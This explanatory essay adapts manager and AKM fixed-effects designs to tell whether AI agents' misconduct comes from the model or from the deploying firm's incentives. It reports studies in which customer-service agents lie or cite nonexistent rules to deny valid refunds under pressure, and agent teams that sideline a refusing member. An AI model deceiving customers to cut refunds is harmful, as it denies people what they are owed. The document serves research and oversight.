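# Manager fixed-effects designs as a way to separate AI models' dispositions from firms' incentives

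## The problem: did the model or the firm's incentives cause the behavior?

A manager fixed-effects design is a statistical method for estimating how much of a company's conduct comes from the person in charge and how much from the company. Economists developed it to study executives. They followed executives who changed firms and checked whether a habit, such as buying other companies, moved with them. Bertrand and Schoar did this in *Managing with Style* (2003) for about 500 top managers of large American firms.

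AI agents raise the same question. An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it read messages, look things up and take actions such as issuing a payment. Many firms can run agents on the same model, each with its own instructions and targets. When one of those firms treats its customers badly, the cause may be the model, the firm's incentives or both. One way to find out is to treat the model as the "manager" and compare what happens when it works in different firms.

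Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent to answer refund requests. The retailer's written policy is to refund any item that arrives broken. But it also scores the agent on refunds avoided, and its engineers keep whichever version of the agent's instructions raises that score. An audit then finds that the agent refused 12% of valid claims, often by citing a rule that does not exist.

The retailer is invented, but real companies face similar complaints. In October 2026 New York City proposed a rule that would make businesses tell customers when they are dealing with an automated system and let them talk to a person instead. The city's consumer protection commissioner, Samuel Levine, accused companies of hiding behind technology to "stymie refunds" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

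### What could explain the refusals

The agent may refuse valid claims because of the model's disposition, a tendency that a model carries from one deployment to another. Perhaps its training made it too quick to classify claims as fraud. It would then turn away honest customers even at a shop that didn't track refunds, and changing the retailer's targets would help little. The remedy would be to retrain or replace the model. Every other firm that uses it would have the same problem, so a regulator would want to talk to the developer.

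The cause may instead be the firm's incentives, meaning the targets, rewards, penalties and metrics it sets for the agents and people working in it. An AI agent draws no salary, but incentives can reach it through its instructions, through scores that decide which version the firm keeps, or through rewards in further training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) cites Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result that strong incentives for one measurable activity can draw effort away from other valuable ones. A retailer can count the refunds it avoids more easily than it can measure fair treatment. An article in the business magazine Entrepreneur blames the company that deploys the chatbot, because "AI does what it's told." If incentives are the cause, a new model at the same retailer would soon refuse about as many valid claims as the old one, and the retailer would have to change the target.

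The third possibility is that the target makes some models behave badly but not others. The experiment closest to the retailer's case suggests that this happens often. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models as customer-service agents in eight fields, including retail refunds, airline refunds and security deposits. Each model first answered a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to, with no customer present and nothing at stake. The researchers scored only the cases that the model got right, so that ignorance could not explain a later denial. The model then received a private note. In the retail version, the note described heavy pressure to cut cash refunds and told the model to avoid paying one "by any means available", without mentioning lies.

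Three models, including GPT-5.5, made no false claims under this pressure, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in slightly more than half of cases. When the note asked only for an accurate resolution, none of the sixteen models with reported results made false claims in more than 2.1% of cases.

Without the note, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost stops lying. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5.5 and keeping the note also stops the lying. The harm needed both the model and the note, so "was it the model or the incentive?" has no single answer for that pairing. A better question is how much the conduct would change if the firm replaced one and kept the other. The rates may not carry over to real shops, because the note is blunter than many real targets and the customers were simulated, but the pattern is what matters for the retailer.

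### Why averages mislead

The audit of the retailer found 12 refusals per 100 valid claims. The firm could account for all 12, or for 2 with the model accounting for the other 10, or the split could be anything else. More data from the same retailer would make the total more precise but would not help determine the split.

A fixed effect is a constant, estimated for one unit (a manager, a model, a firm), that captures everything lasting about that unit. The model effect is the part of an outcome that stays the same when an AI model is used at different firms, measured relative to other models. The firm effect is the part that stays the same whichever model a firm uses.

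The table adds two more firms and two more models to the example, with invented rates of wrong refusals per 100 valid claims. Firm C is the retailer. In the table, each model adds the same number of wrong refusals at every firm, a simplifying assumption that the experiment with the private note gives some reason to doubt.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A (checks a sample of refusals) | 2 | 5 | **10** |
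| Firm B (sets no refund target) | 6 | **9** | 14 |
| Firm C (scores refunds avoided) | **12** | 15 | 20 |

Each firm uses only one model, so nobody sees more than the three numbers in bold. Someone who ranks the models by average conduct would conclude that X is the worst, at 12, though it is the best model in every row. Someone who ranks the firms would conclude that A and C are much alike, at 10 and 12, though C would refuse 10 more valid claims per 100 than A if they used the same model. Both conclusions are wrong because the firm with the harshest target happens to use the mildest model.

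The opposite pairing can make either effect look larger than it is. If A used X and C used Z, the outsider would see 2 and 20 and could attribute the whole gap of 18 to the models or to the firms, although the models account for 8 and the firms for 10. A larger sample does not fix this if firms with harsh targets tend to buy the same model, because that model's average will still include the effect of those targets.

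Research on coding agents has already faced a similar problem, which is to separate the model's effect from that of the scaffold, the software around a model (prompts, tools, memory, control flow) that turns it into an agent. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analyzed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software. Across all the runs, it attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the particular pair. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. For most of those runs, the data could not separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, so the split depended largely on the statistical model's starting assumptions. When Bulut kept only the 35 runs in which every model had worked in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had held at least two models, the model's share rose to 81% and the scaffold's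 fell to 14%. That estimate is still imprecise, with an uncertainty interval for the model's share from 54% to 93%.

Other studies of coding agents reach different conclusions. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that the model is the main driver of both results and behavior, and that comparing agents without controlling for the model confuses the model's ability with the system's design. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), behavior varied more across frameworks (scaffolds) than across model families in 44 of 63 comparisons. The two papers may have measured different things. Either way, skill at repairing software is a poor guide to whether the model or the firm is responsible for a refused refund, and nobody should assume the answer in advance.

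### Following a model from firm to firm

When a firm switches from one AI model to another, we can separate the model's effect from the firm's. Suppose Firm C replaces Model X with Model Y and changes nothing else. Wrong refusals rise from 12 to 15, so Y produces 3 more than X. Firm B also uses Y but has only 9 wrong refusals. The gap of 6 between B and C must come from the firms, because both now use the same model. We can also infer that X would have produced 6 wrong refusals at Firm B, which has never used it. The effects of Firm A and Model Z remain unknown, because nothing yet connects them to the other firms and models.

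When a firm switches AI models, conduct that changes with the model points to the model, while conduct that persists points to the firm's incentives. Labor economists use the same logic to separate the part of a wage that a worker would earn at any firm from the part that a firm would pay any worker. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026) identifies job moves as the feature that lets researchers recover the two parts, provided that the moves are exogenous. For AI models, this would mean that the timing and direction of a switch are unrelated to other changes in the firm's conduct. That condition is hard to meet, because a retailer under pressure from a regulator may well replace its model and drop its refund target in the same week.

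A firm effect also doesn't show that incentives caused the behavior, because it includes everything else lasting about the firm, such as muddled order records, a vague returns policy, or the scaffold its engineers built. Even the tone a firm picks can matter. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same return requests under a deliberately ambiguous policy and varied the agent's assigned personality. In all four models, agents with a "direct" personality denied the most requests and "very helpful" ones the fewest, although no target was involved. To isolate the effect of incentives, an analyst needs a firm that changes its targets but keeps its model, or firms that differ in little besides their targets.

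The refund example counts only valid claims because an auditor can learn very little about misconduct from a refusal when the policy allows several answers. In the same experiment, the four models all reached the same outcome in just 4.2% of 400 scenarios under the ambiguous policy. Some of this disagreement was chance, since a single model often changed its decision when run again on the same case.

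Switching models also cannot reveal a fault that all models share, because the design measures model effects only relative to one another. If every model on the market wrongly refused 4 claims in 100 for the same reason, every firm effect would include those 4 refusals, and the design would attribute them to the firms.

### Firms with fewer people in them

At a retailer with one chatbot, a manager can read the transcripts and step in. That gets harder as agents take over more of the work, a shift that has gone furthest at AI companies. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), these companies now acknowledge running tens of thousands of agents internally at once, with a total running time far above total human labor. "Handoff" is the process of delegating a company's AI research to agents until humans no longer direct, execute, review or authorize any of it. AI developers are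 unusual firms, and the process is incomplete even there. But if a firm completed it, few people would be left whose decisions could explain what the firm did.

Testing the model alone would also be an unsafe way to judge such a firm. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that had roles such as research director and cost specialist. The teams did better on business goals but followed the developer's published rules of behavior less closely. On consulting tasks with the model Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of that gap came from single agents refusing the job outright, but 2.27 points remained with refusals excluded. Agents with a narrow task overlooked the wider ethical limits. When one agent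 refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model shows the gap. Where it appears, the single agent and the team use the same model, so the difference has to come from how the firm arranges its agents, which the design counts as part of the firm effect.

Firms of this kind also make the two effects harder to separate. If agents write the targets for other agents, switching models may also change the targets, so some of what looks like the firm's incentives changes with the model. An analyst who sees conduct change after a switch would be right to attribute the change to the model, but should not conclude that the targets played no part.

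### What researchers have tried so far

Several groups have tested different models under the same set of pressures in the laboratory. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) put eight models through matched economic decisions, such as setting a wage, and varied whether the pressure to break a rule came from the agent's own performance goal, the user or someone else. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) ran six models through 210 workplace tasks under 16 organizational conditions, which varied the supervisor's demands, the messages from fellow agents and the agent's stored memories. All six models behaved worse under harmful versions of these conditions.

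In these experiments, unlike in field data, the researcher decides which model faces which pressure, so firms' preferences among models can't distort the comparison. But the experiments don't involve real firms. The pressure is a few paragraphs of text, and the models compared share one scaffold, whereas a real retailer picks its model, builds software around it, and keeps adjusting both when results are poor. Bulut's analysis comes closest to the calculations of the full design, but it concerns coding ability. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have followed AI models across real firms and separated those firms' misconduct into model effects and firm effects.

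## How economists estimated executives' styles, and what critics found

Two large companies in the same industry can have similar assets and profits and still borrow very different amounts. Economists had mostly tried to explain such gaps by features of the firm, its industry or the market, but much of the variation remained unexplained. Bertrand and Schoar asked whether top managers could account for some of the rest, and concluded that managers do have lasting styles. Many researchers have since used their method to study subjects from tax avoidance to bank risk. But critics later showed that the method can also find a "style" for managers at firms where they never worked.

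### The data and the equation

Bertrand and Schoar combined Forbes magazine's records of the chief executives of the 800 largest American firms from 1969 to 1999 with Execucomp data on the five best-paid executives at 1,500 listed firms from 1992 to 1999. They kept firms where at least one top manager also appeared in the records at another firm, and they required a stay of at least three years at each so that the manager had time to change something. They dropped banks, insurers and utilities, which left about 600 firms and just over 500 managers. Of the 117 managers who moved from one chief executive job to another, 63% changed industry.

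For each company policy, such as borrowing or acquisitions, they estimated this equation:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \beta X_{it} + \lambda_{CEO} + \lambda_{CFO} + \lambda_{Others} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Each observation is one firm in one year. The terms are:

- $y_{it}$ is the policy at firm $i$ in year $t$, for example the firm's leverage (its debt as a share of debt plus equity).
- $\alpha_t$ is a year effect. It captures whatever moved all firms together that year, such as a recession.
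- $\gamma_i$ is the firm effect, one constant for each firm.
- $\beta X_{it}$ adjusts for facts about the firm that change over time, such as its size and profitability.
- The three $\lambda$ terms are the manager effects. Each manager seen at two or more firms gets one constant, which applies in every year that the manager works at a firm in the data. Bertrand and Schoar sorted the managers by their last job: chief executive (CEO), chief financial officer (CFO) or another top post, such as head of a division.
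- $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever remains.

Suppose a firm's leverage is normally 30% but rises to 36% under a certain manager. The manager then moves to a firm where leverage is normally 50%, and it rises to 54%. Leverage was 6 points above normal in the first job and 4 points above in the second, so the estimated manager effect is about 5 points. If leverage at the second firm had instead fallen to 46%, the estimate would be about 1 point.

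The method can't estimate an effect for a manager who spent the whole period at one firm, because the manager's constant and the firm's constant apply in exactly the same years. A normal level of 30% for the firm plus a manager effect of 6 percentage points fits the data as well as a normal level of 36% and no manager effect.

The equation can also estimate an effect for a manager who worked at only one firm, for only some of the years, because the firm's other years provide a comparison. But Bertrand and Schoar left these managers out of their main estimates. Such an effect is only the difference between two periods at the same firm, and many things besides the manager may have changed between them.

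### What the managers accounted for

Bertrand and Schoar measured how much managers mattered by comparing the equation's adjusted R² with and without the manager effects. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation that an equation accounts for, with a deduction for every added term. The deduction is needed because 500 extra constants would improve the fit even if they meant nothing. Adding the manager effects raised adjusted R² by more than four percentage points on average.

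They also tested directly whether habits moved with managers, because a better fit does not show this. They measured how far each firm's policy departed from what the firm, the year and the firm's finances predicted, and averaged the departures over each manager's stay. Then they checked how well a manager's average in the first job predicted the average in the second. In the table, a carryover of 1 means that the whole departure reappeared at the second firm, and 0 means that none of it did.

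| Policy | Adjusted R² without managers | With managers | Carryover to second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% | 0.49 |
| Leverage | 39% | 41% | 0.40 |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Cash holdings | 77% | 80% | 0.74 |
| Investment in plant and equipment | 91% | 96% | 0.05 |
| Overheads as a share of sales | 46% | 83% | 0.14 |

If a manager's first firm had one extra point of leverage, the second had 0.4 extra points on average, which Bertrand and Schoar describe as about half. The acquisition effects were also large. A manager at the 25th percentile was associated with roughly half an acquisition fewer per year, and one at the 75th with a little over 0.4 more, while the average firm made about 0.7 per year.

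The last two rows suggest that adjusted R² is a poor measure of "style" if the word means something a manager takes along to the next job. Adding manager effects raised adjusted R² for overheads by 37 points, far more than for any other outcome, yet very little of a manager's record on overheads reappeared in the next job. Little carried over for investment either. For cash holdings, the gain in fit was small, but the carryover was 0.74.

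Managers may differ in how they report profits as well as in how much profit their firms make, so Bertrand and Schoar analyzed both return on assets and operating cash flow, which is harder to manipulate. Chief executives' effects were statistically significant on both measures. Chief financial officers' effects were significant for return on assets but disappeared for cash flow, as one would expect if some of them mainly changed the accounts. Similarly, if a study of AI agents relies on the agents' own records of their refusals, differences between agents may partly reflect how they keep those records.

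Bertrand and Schoar also estimated how managers respond to circumstances. Some firms invest more when the stock market values them highly relative to their assets (a ratio called Tobin's Q), and others when they have cash available. To test whether these responses vary by manager, they gave each manager slopes as well as a constant. A manager's slope for Tobin's Q, for example, is how much investment under that manager rises when Tobin's Q rises. Letting the slopes differ raised adjusted R² from 95% to 98%. Managers who responded more to Tobin's Q tended to respond less to cash. For an AI model, the corresponding slope would be how much its refusals increase when a firm adds a refund target. A single constant per model cannot capture this change.

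### Did the managers change the firms?

Bertrand and Schoar's stated aim is to find out whether policies change systematically with the identity of the manager. They say they are not estimating a causal effect, and write that "there is no such thing as a random allocation of top executives."

They did try to rule out one explanation in which managers have no effect. Suppose a manager happens to work at a firm during a run of acquisitions. The board of another firm, already planning to expand, mistakes this for a talent and hires the manager. The second firm then makes the acquisitions it would have made under anyone, and the manager appears to have an "acquisition style".

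If that were common, some of the change should come before the manager arrives. Bertrand and Schoar therefore ran a placebo test, repeating the carryover calculation as if each manager had joined the second firm three years early and left on the real date of arrival. The figure fell from 0.49 to −0.02 for acquisitions, from 0.40 to 0.02 for leverage and from 0.80 to 0.06 for dividends, so most of the change at these firms came after the manager arrived.

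This is good evidence about timing, but it doesn't rule out a similar explanation, which Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge in a footnote. A board may decide on a new direction and wait for the new executive before acting, just as a retailer may change its refund target and its AI model together.

### Chief executives who died or fell ill

One way to separate executives' styles from the board's intentions is to study unplanned departures. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, compared firms' policies after exogenous departures of chief executives with policies after ordinary ones. An earlier version, which the three economists summarized in *Managers Who Lack Style* (posted by Small, 2011), covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007. It counted deaths, health problems and, in some parts of the analysis, natural retirements as exogenous.

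The average change after a death would not be very informative, because if styles differ, some successors will borrow more than the person they replace and others less, and the two will roughly cancel. So Fee and colleagues tested whether policies varied more than usual after these departures, in either direction, and found that they did not. The earlier version reports no significant abnormal change in asset growth, investment, leverage or profitability.

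After ordinary departures, by contrast, policies shifted by abnormally large amounts, and the shifts were larger where the firm probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues take this as a sign that boards pick new chief executives for the changes they will make. On that reading, the board decides on the plan, but the manager still matters because the board needs somebody with the right style to carry it out. They also report that styles do not transfer from one employer to another, which directly contradicts the carryover results.

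The null result after deaths is weaker evidence against style than it appears. Although deaths are close to random, boards choose the successors. A board that liked how the firm was run can look for someone similar, and policies will then barely change even if managers in general differ a great deal. Bertrand and Schoar had made this point ten years earlier, arguing that if boards match managers to a strategy and the strategy stays the same, a new manager's style continues the predecessor's. A retailer that loses its AI model without warning can likewise choose a replacement that behaves like the old one.

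Researchers still use deaths for a narrower purpose. *Good and Bad CEOs* (2026) aims to measure what each deceased chief executive contributed relative to their successor. Contrary to Fee and colleagues' results, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon used hospital stays to show that chief executives significantly affect investment and profitability, as *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) notes. But studies of hospital stays compare having a chief executive with temporarily lacking one. A firm may suffer while its leader is away even if any other competent leader would have made the same decisions.

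### Managers at firms where they never worked

Fee and colleagues also criticized the F-test, the standard check on whether a set of manager effects is real. It compares how much the manager effects improve the model's fit with how much chance alone would improve it. Bertrand and Schoar relied on the test throughout, and for most policies their results were highly significant.

Fee and colleagues randomly reassigned chief executives who had moved between firms to hiring firms they had never joined. They repeated this 1,000 times and ran the same regression each time. The typical scrambled data set still produced highly significant "style" effects, and in some cases the median F-statistic was larger than in the real data, according to a passage that an econometrician quotes in the blog post *Faulty Logic?* (2023).

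Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to reproduce the 2003 study and found manager effects that were generally smaller and less significant than the originals. They then randomly reassigned the periods managers had spent at each firm, placing managers at firms where they hadn't worked. The results were generally as strong as with the real data. Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model*, adds that across 14 outcomes and three types of executive, significant effects were more common in the scrambled data than in the real data.

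Jarosiewicz and Ross conclude that the apparent power of manager effects "may be largely a statistical artifact". They allow that managers may have real styles that are too complex to show up in financial statements.

### Why slow drift looks like style

A manager who never worked at a firm can still appear to affect its policies, because most company policies change slowly. A firm with unusually high debt this year will probably have high debt next year, whoever is in charge, because paying it down takes time. This persistence, which statisticians call serial correlation, makes any five consecutive years at a firm likely to sit mostly above or mostly below its long-run average. If an analyst attaches a manager's name to those years, the estimated manager effect will include the difference.

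Suppose managers have no influence on a firm's debt, and this year's departure from the firm's normal debt level has a correlation of 0.8 with last year's. If the years were independent, a five-year average would have 20% of the variance of a single year. With this correlation, it has about 72%. A standard F-test assumes independence, so it counts five years of high debt as five separate pieces of evidence, when they are closer to one piece repeated. As a result, ordinary drift appears too large to be chance.

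Randomly reassigning managers to firms doesn't solve this problem, because the policies of the firms that receive them also drift over time. Carow recounts that Fee and colleagues confirmed this explanation by replacing the real policies with simulated numbers that drifted over time. Although no manager could have influenced those numbers, the manager effects were still significant.

When Bertrand and Schoar added managers seen at only one firm, the manager effects looked even stronger. They reported this without alarm, but drift may explain it too. An effect for a one-firm manager has to fit only one block of years, while a mover's effect has to fit two blocks at different firms, whose drifts will often partly cancel. Including more one-firm managers would therefore strengthen the results even if no manager had a style.

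As a precaution, they allowed for correlation between a firm's observations in different years when calculating standard errors. They also repeated the analysis using one average for each manager at each firm instead of yearly data. They say the results held up but do not show them.

Carow reports that Jarosiewicz and Ross also scrambled the managers in the carryover test and again found patterns similar to those in the real data. Serial correlation within each firm does not explain this on its own, because if two firms drift separately, a high spell at one does not help predict the level at the other. Shared timing may be part of the explanation. Carow cites Blettner and colleagues' 2012 objection that year effects remove only the average influence of a boom or slump, although some firms are much better placed for it than others.

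### Is scrambling a fair test?

The econometrician in *Faulty Logic?* calls the scrambling test "nonsense" and offers a simulation as proof. The simulation has 100 firms and 100 chief executives over ten periods, with large chief-executive effects built in. All the executives change firms after the fourth period. The F-statistic was 162 with the correct assignments and about 50 with scrambled ones, which is still highly significant. Because the effects were real by construction, a significant result after scrambling cannot show that the effects found with the correct assignments are false.

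This is probably because the scrambled names, though wrong, still change on the right date. In the simulation, each firm's outcome jumps when its leader changes, so the equation can fit the jumps even with the wrong names. This explanation is simpler than the blog post's, which relies on the algebra of intercepts.

Carow reached a similar conclusion with a larger simulation in which several people could influence each firm at once, as on a board of directors. He generated 10,000 data sets with real person effects, and the F-test detected them in every one. The test remained significant after scrambling in 8,774 data sets, so anyone who treated that as proof of an artifact would have wrongly dismissed real effects in those cases.

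He also found the opposite error. In another 10,000 data sets, firms differed from each other but people had no effect, and the F-test still showed significant person effects in 2,489. These false alarms came mostly from data in which few people changed firms. They occurred in every run when only 5% of people moved, and in 582 runs out of 1,000 when 15% did. The effect of someone who never moves is hard to separate from their firm's, so lasting differences between firms end up in the person's estimate. This problem is separate from drift, which these data sets did not include. It probably matters less for the 2003 study, which estimated effects only for movers, than for later studies that also estimate them for people who stayed at one firm.

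None of this vindicates the original F-tests. In the blog post's simulation, the correct assignments beat the scrambled ones by three to one. In Carow's simulations with real person effects, the correct assignments accounted for more of the variation than the scrambled ones in 9,064 of 10,000 runs. But when Jarosiewicz and Ross made the comparison with actual managers, the correct assignments generally had no advantage. The fact that scrambled effects can be significant does not answer this damaging result.

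Carow's remedy is to set a benchmark. The analyst scrambles the real data and records how much explanatory power the person effects lose. Then the analyst keeps the same people, firms and dates but substitutes a simulated outcome in which people do matter, and scrambles that. If the simulated outcome loses a lot and the real one loses little, the real effects are suspect. If both lose little, the data set cannot settle the question. (This is a relative of the permutation test, a general way to judge significance by reshuffling labels.)

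In a similar dispute about profits, the results depend heavily on the statistical model. Fitza found in 2014 that chief executives appeared to account for about 18% of the variation in firm performance, but that randomly generated data would produce a figure of about 13%. Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied that Fitza's method was poorly suited to nested data, in which each executive's years are grouped within a firm. According to Carow, their multilevel model cut the share due to chance from 13% to 0.1%. Fitza answered that the original finding also holds under multilevel models.

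### Managers and market risk

The strongest later support for the method comes from Schoar and colleagues, who applied it to systematic risk, the part of a company's risk that comes from movements in the whole stock market. The usual measure is beta. A stock with a beta of 1.2 tends to rise or fall by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. The researchers followed 1,683 managers who moved among 1,675 firms between 1992 and 2016.

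Adding manager effects raised adjusted R² from 42.9% to 50.1%. Fee and colleagues had objected that an F-test can be significant even if only one manager in the sample has an effect, so Schoar and colleagues also counted how many individual effects were significant. They found 703 out of 1,628 at the 5% level, where chance would produce 81. The typical effects were also substantial. A manager at the 25th percentile was associated with a beta about 0.20 lower, and one at the 75th with a beta about 0.16 higher. The average firm's beta was 1.08.

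The problem of drift still partly applies to these figures. The joint F-test does not account for correlation across a firm's years, because the usual correction does not work with so many manager effects. The counts of individual effects use the correction, but it is reliable only with many firms, and most managers worked at just two.

Schoar and colleagues also plotted beta around the year of hiring. When a "beta-increasing" manager arrived, beta rose at once and stayed up. But they had classified the managers using effects estimated from the same firms and mostly the same years, so part of the jump was bound to appear.

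They found larger manager effects, whether positive or negative, in smaller firms and in firms without an independent board, and they suggest that managers have more freedom there. The board result fits that explanation well, but the small-firm result could also come from noise, because noisier data produce larger estimates in both directions. In a check they mention only in a footnote, manager effects were also larger at firms whose betas varied the most.

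A finding about early careers is harder to dismiss as noise. Managers who turned 24 during a recession had effects on beta that were 0.24 lower on average, and a person's year of birth cannot depend on how a firm's beta drifts decades later. But this is only one result, significant at the 5% level, and the same test found nothing for age or gender. Schoar and colleagues repeat the 2003 warning that none of this is causal, since a board that expects a rising market may look for a manager who takes risks.

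### How much of the case for style remains

The dispute is over whether the differences economists estimated by following executives from firm to firm were real. Nobody in it has challenged the basic logic of the method. For the financial policies in the 2003 study, the evidence is now weak. The F-tests and the gains in adjusted R² show very little, because random assignments produced about the same results. The carryover figures were the strongest original evidence, but Fee and colleagues found no transfer between employers, and the scrambled data showed similar patterns.

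Managers probably do differ in ways that they take with them from job to job, but the better evidence for this comes from outside the data on executives' careers. *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned managers to several teams and controlled for each person's skills. Some managers consistently got more out of their teams than the members' skills would predict, and a good manager had about twice as much impact on a team as a good worker. People who volunteered to manage did worse than those chosen by lottery, partly because they were overconfident. The way an organization picks its managers therefore affects how good they are, a problem that random assignment removes but data on executives' careers cannot. However, the experiment studied small teams rather than large corporations, and it measured skill at running a team, not a preference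 for debt or acquisitions.

If an analyst applied the 2003 design to AI models, a significant F-test alone would show almost nothing, because a retailer's rate of wrong refusals also drifts as its products, its staff and fraudsters' methods change. The analyst would need to show that the real pairings of models and firms explain more of the variation in that rate than randomly shuffled pairings do, and that a model with unusually many wrong refusals at one firm has unusually many at the next.

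## The equation rewritten for AI models, and what it can identify

The equation for executives resembles an older one from the study of wages, which is easier to adapt to AI models. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, studied more than a million French workers at over 500,000 firms. They divided each person's pay into a part due to observable characteristics, a part due to the person, a part due to the employer and a remainder. The first three parts could be correlated in any way, so the method still worked if highly paid people tended to work at high-paying firms. Economists now call this the AKM model, after the three surnames. Kline (2024), in *Firm Wage Effects*, reports that some of the original findings were artifacts of an inaccurate approximation, but the equation became standard.

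For AI models, it becomes:

$$y_{ft} = \mu_{m(f,t)} + \phi_f + \tau_t + \beta X_{ft} + \varepsilon_{ft}$$

- $y_{ft}$ is the outcome at firm $f$ in period $t$, for example wrong refusals per 100 valid refund claims.
- $\mu_{m(f,t)}$ is the model effect. The subscript $m(f,t)$ stands for whichever model firm $f$ uses in period $t$, and each model has the same constant wherever it works.
- $\phi_f$ is the firm effect, which stays behind when the firm replaces its model.
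- $\tau_t$ is the time effect, shared by all firms, for example from a holiday rush or a new kind of fraud.
- $\beta X_{ft}$ adjusts for measured facts about the firm that change over time, such as the share of expensive goods among its sales. Anything that the model itself changes, such as how many customers give up halfway through a claim, should stay out of $X$, because it would absorb part of the model effect.
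- $\varepsilon_{ft}$ is the remainder. It must be unrelated to which model the firm uses and when, a condition that economists call exogenous mobility.

The equation is also additive, meaning that a given model adds the same number of wrong refusals at every firm.

Firms switch between AI models much as workers in wage data move between employers, so the calculation treats the firm as the worker and the model as the employer. How much an analyst can learn about a model depends on how many firms switch to it or away from it.

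### Three retailers, three models

This example has three new retailers, North, South and East, and three models, A, B and C. The table shows wrong refusals per 100 valid claims in each half of a year.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| North | Model A: 2 | Model B: 5 |
| South | Model B: 11 | Model C: 9 |
| East | Model C: 6 | Model C: 6 |

East kept the same model and its rate didn't change, so the time effect is zero. Refusals at North rose by 3 when it replaced A with B, so B's effect is 3 higher than A's. Refusals at South fell by 2 when it replaced B with C, so C's effect is 2 lower than B's. North and South have both used B, with 5 wrong refusals at North and 11 at South, so South's firm effect is 6 higher than North's. South and East have both used C, and East's firm effect is 3 lower than South's.

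These differences are enough to predict the results of untried pairings. South has never used Model A, but it had 11 wrong refusals with Model B, and A produces 3 fewer than B, so the prediction for South with A is 8.

Comparing the models' averages is misleading here too. Model B averages 8 across North and South, and Model A averages 2. That gap of 6 is twice the true difference because only B's average includes South.

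If East's rate had risen from 6 to 7 with the same model, one of North's 3 extra refusals would be due to the time of year, and B's effect would be only 2 above A's. Comparing the change at a firm that switched models with the change at a firm that didn't is called difference-in-differences.

The equation's perfect fit to the table is no evidence that it is right, because the table has six numbers and, once Model A's effect is set to zero, the equation has six unknowns (two model effects, three firm effects and one change over time). Almost any six numbers would fit equally well. Testing the equation requires another pairing that closes a loop. C's effect is 1 above A's, so if East tried Model A, the equation would predict 5 wrong refusals. A result of 9 would mean that something in the equation was wrong or that the figures were very noisy. Kline shows that such loops provide the only restrictions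 the AKM model places on the average wage changes of people who move between connected firms, so data without loops can't contradict it.

### When the chain breaks

Now suppose East uses a fourth model, D, which no other firm has, and still wrongly refuses 6 valid claims in 100. East still helps estimate the time effect, because it kept one model all year. But the data can no longer separate East's firm effect from D's model effect, as with a manager who never changed firms.

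Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1994) met this problem in an imaginary labor market they built for a working-paper version of their study. Three of its nine workers never left the firms that hired them, so the economists could not separate those workers' contributions from their firms' contributions. They set the three workers' effects to zero, which they describe as an arbitrary choice.

A connected set is a group of firms and models linked by switches or shared use, within which an analyst can compare effects. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* describes a simple way to find one in wage data, and the same method applies directly to AI models. The analyst starts with any model, adds every firm that has used it, then adds every model those firms have used, and repeats this until nothing new turns up. In the original example, Model A leads to North, North to Model B, B to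 South, South to Model C, and C to East. If East uses Model D instead of C, the search stops at C and never reaches East. A single trial, such as East running Model A for a month, would connect East to the set.

Large data sets lose many firms this way but few workers. *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?* (Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues, 2022) examined wage records from five countries and found that less than half of firms belonged to the largest connected set, though these employed at least 93% of workers. Data on AI models might be better connected, since many firms buy the same few models, but the exceptions could matter a great deal. A developer that runs an unreleased model only in its own offices has no link to other firms, so the design couldn't separate the model's influence on conduct from the company's.

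### Comparing models that no firm has shared

Models in a connected set can be compared, but the comparison may be unreliable. No firm has used both A and C, so the estimate that C's effect is 1 higher than A's comes from adding North's change (up 3 from A to B) to South's (down 2 from B to C). If North is an airline and South sells furniture, this sum combines changes in two different businesses and may not be accurate for either.

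Huang, Lamadon and colleagues (2026), in *Do Firm Effects Add Up?*, measured how much wage studies depend on such chains. They proved that the estimated difference between any two firms is a weighted average, with positive weights, over all the chains of job moves that connect them. They calculated these weights using records from the Veneto region of Italy. Very few comparisons put any weight on people who had moved directly between the two firms. On average, 90.3% of the weight went to chains that passed through an industry other than the two firms' own. Estimates from different chains between the same two firms also differed by more than chance would explain.

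Huang and colleagues conclude that the estimated differences between firms should not be read as describing how wages change when people move between them. Kline, who had studied the same Italian records, was more positive, calling the estimates "remarkably accurate (albeit imperfect)" as a summary of movers' wage changes. The two conclusions are compatible to some extent, because an equation can summarize thousands of moves well and still be wrong about a particular pair of firms. Questions about AI models are often about a particular pair. A regulator who wants to know whether Model C treats customers worse than Model A gets little help from an equation that is right on average across all models.

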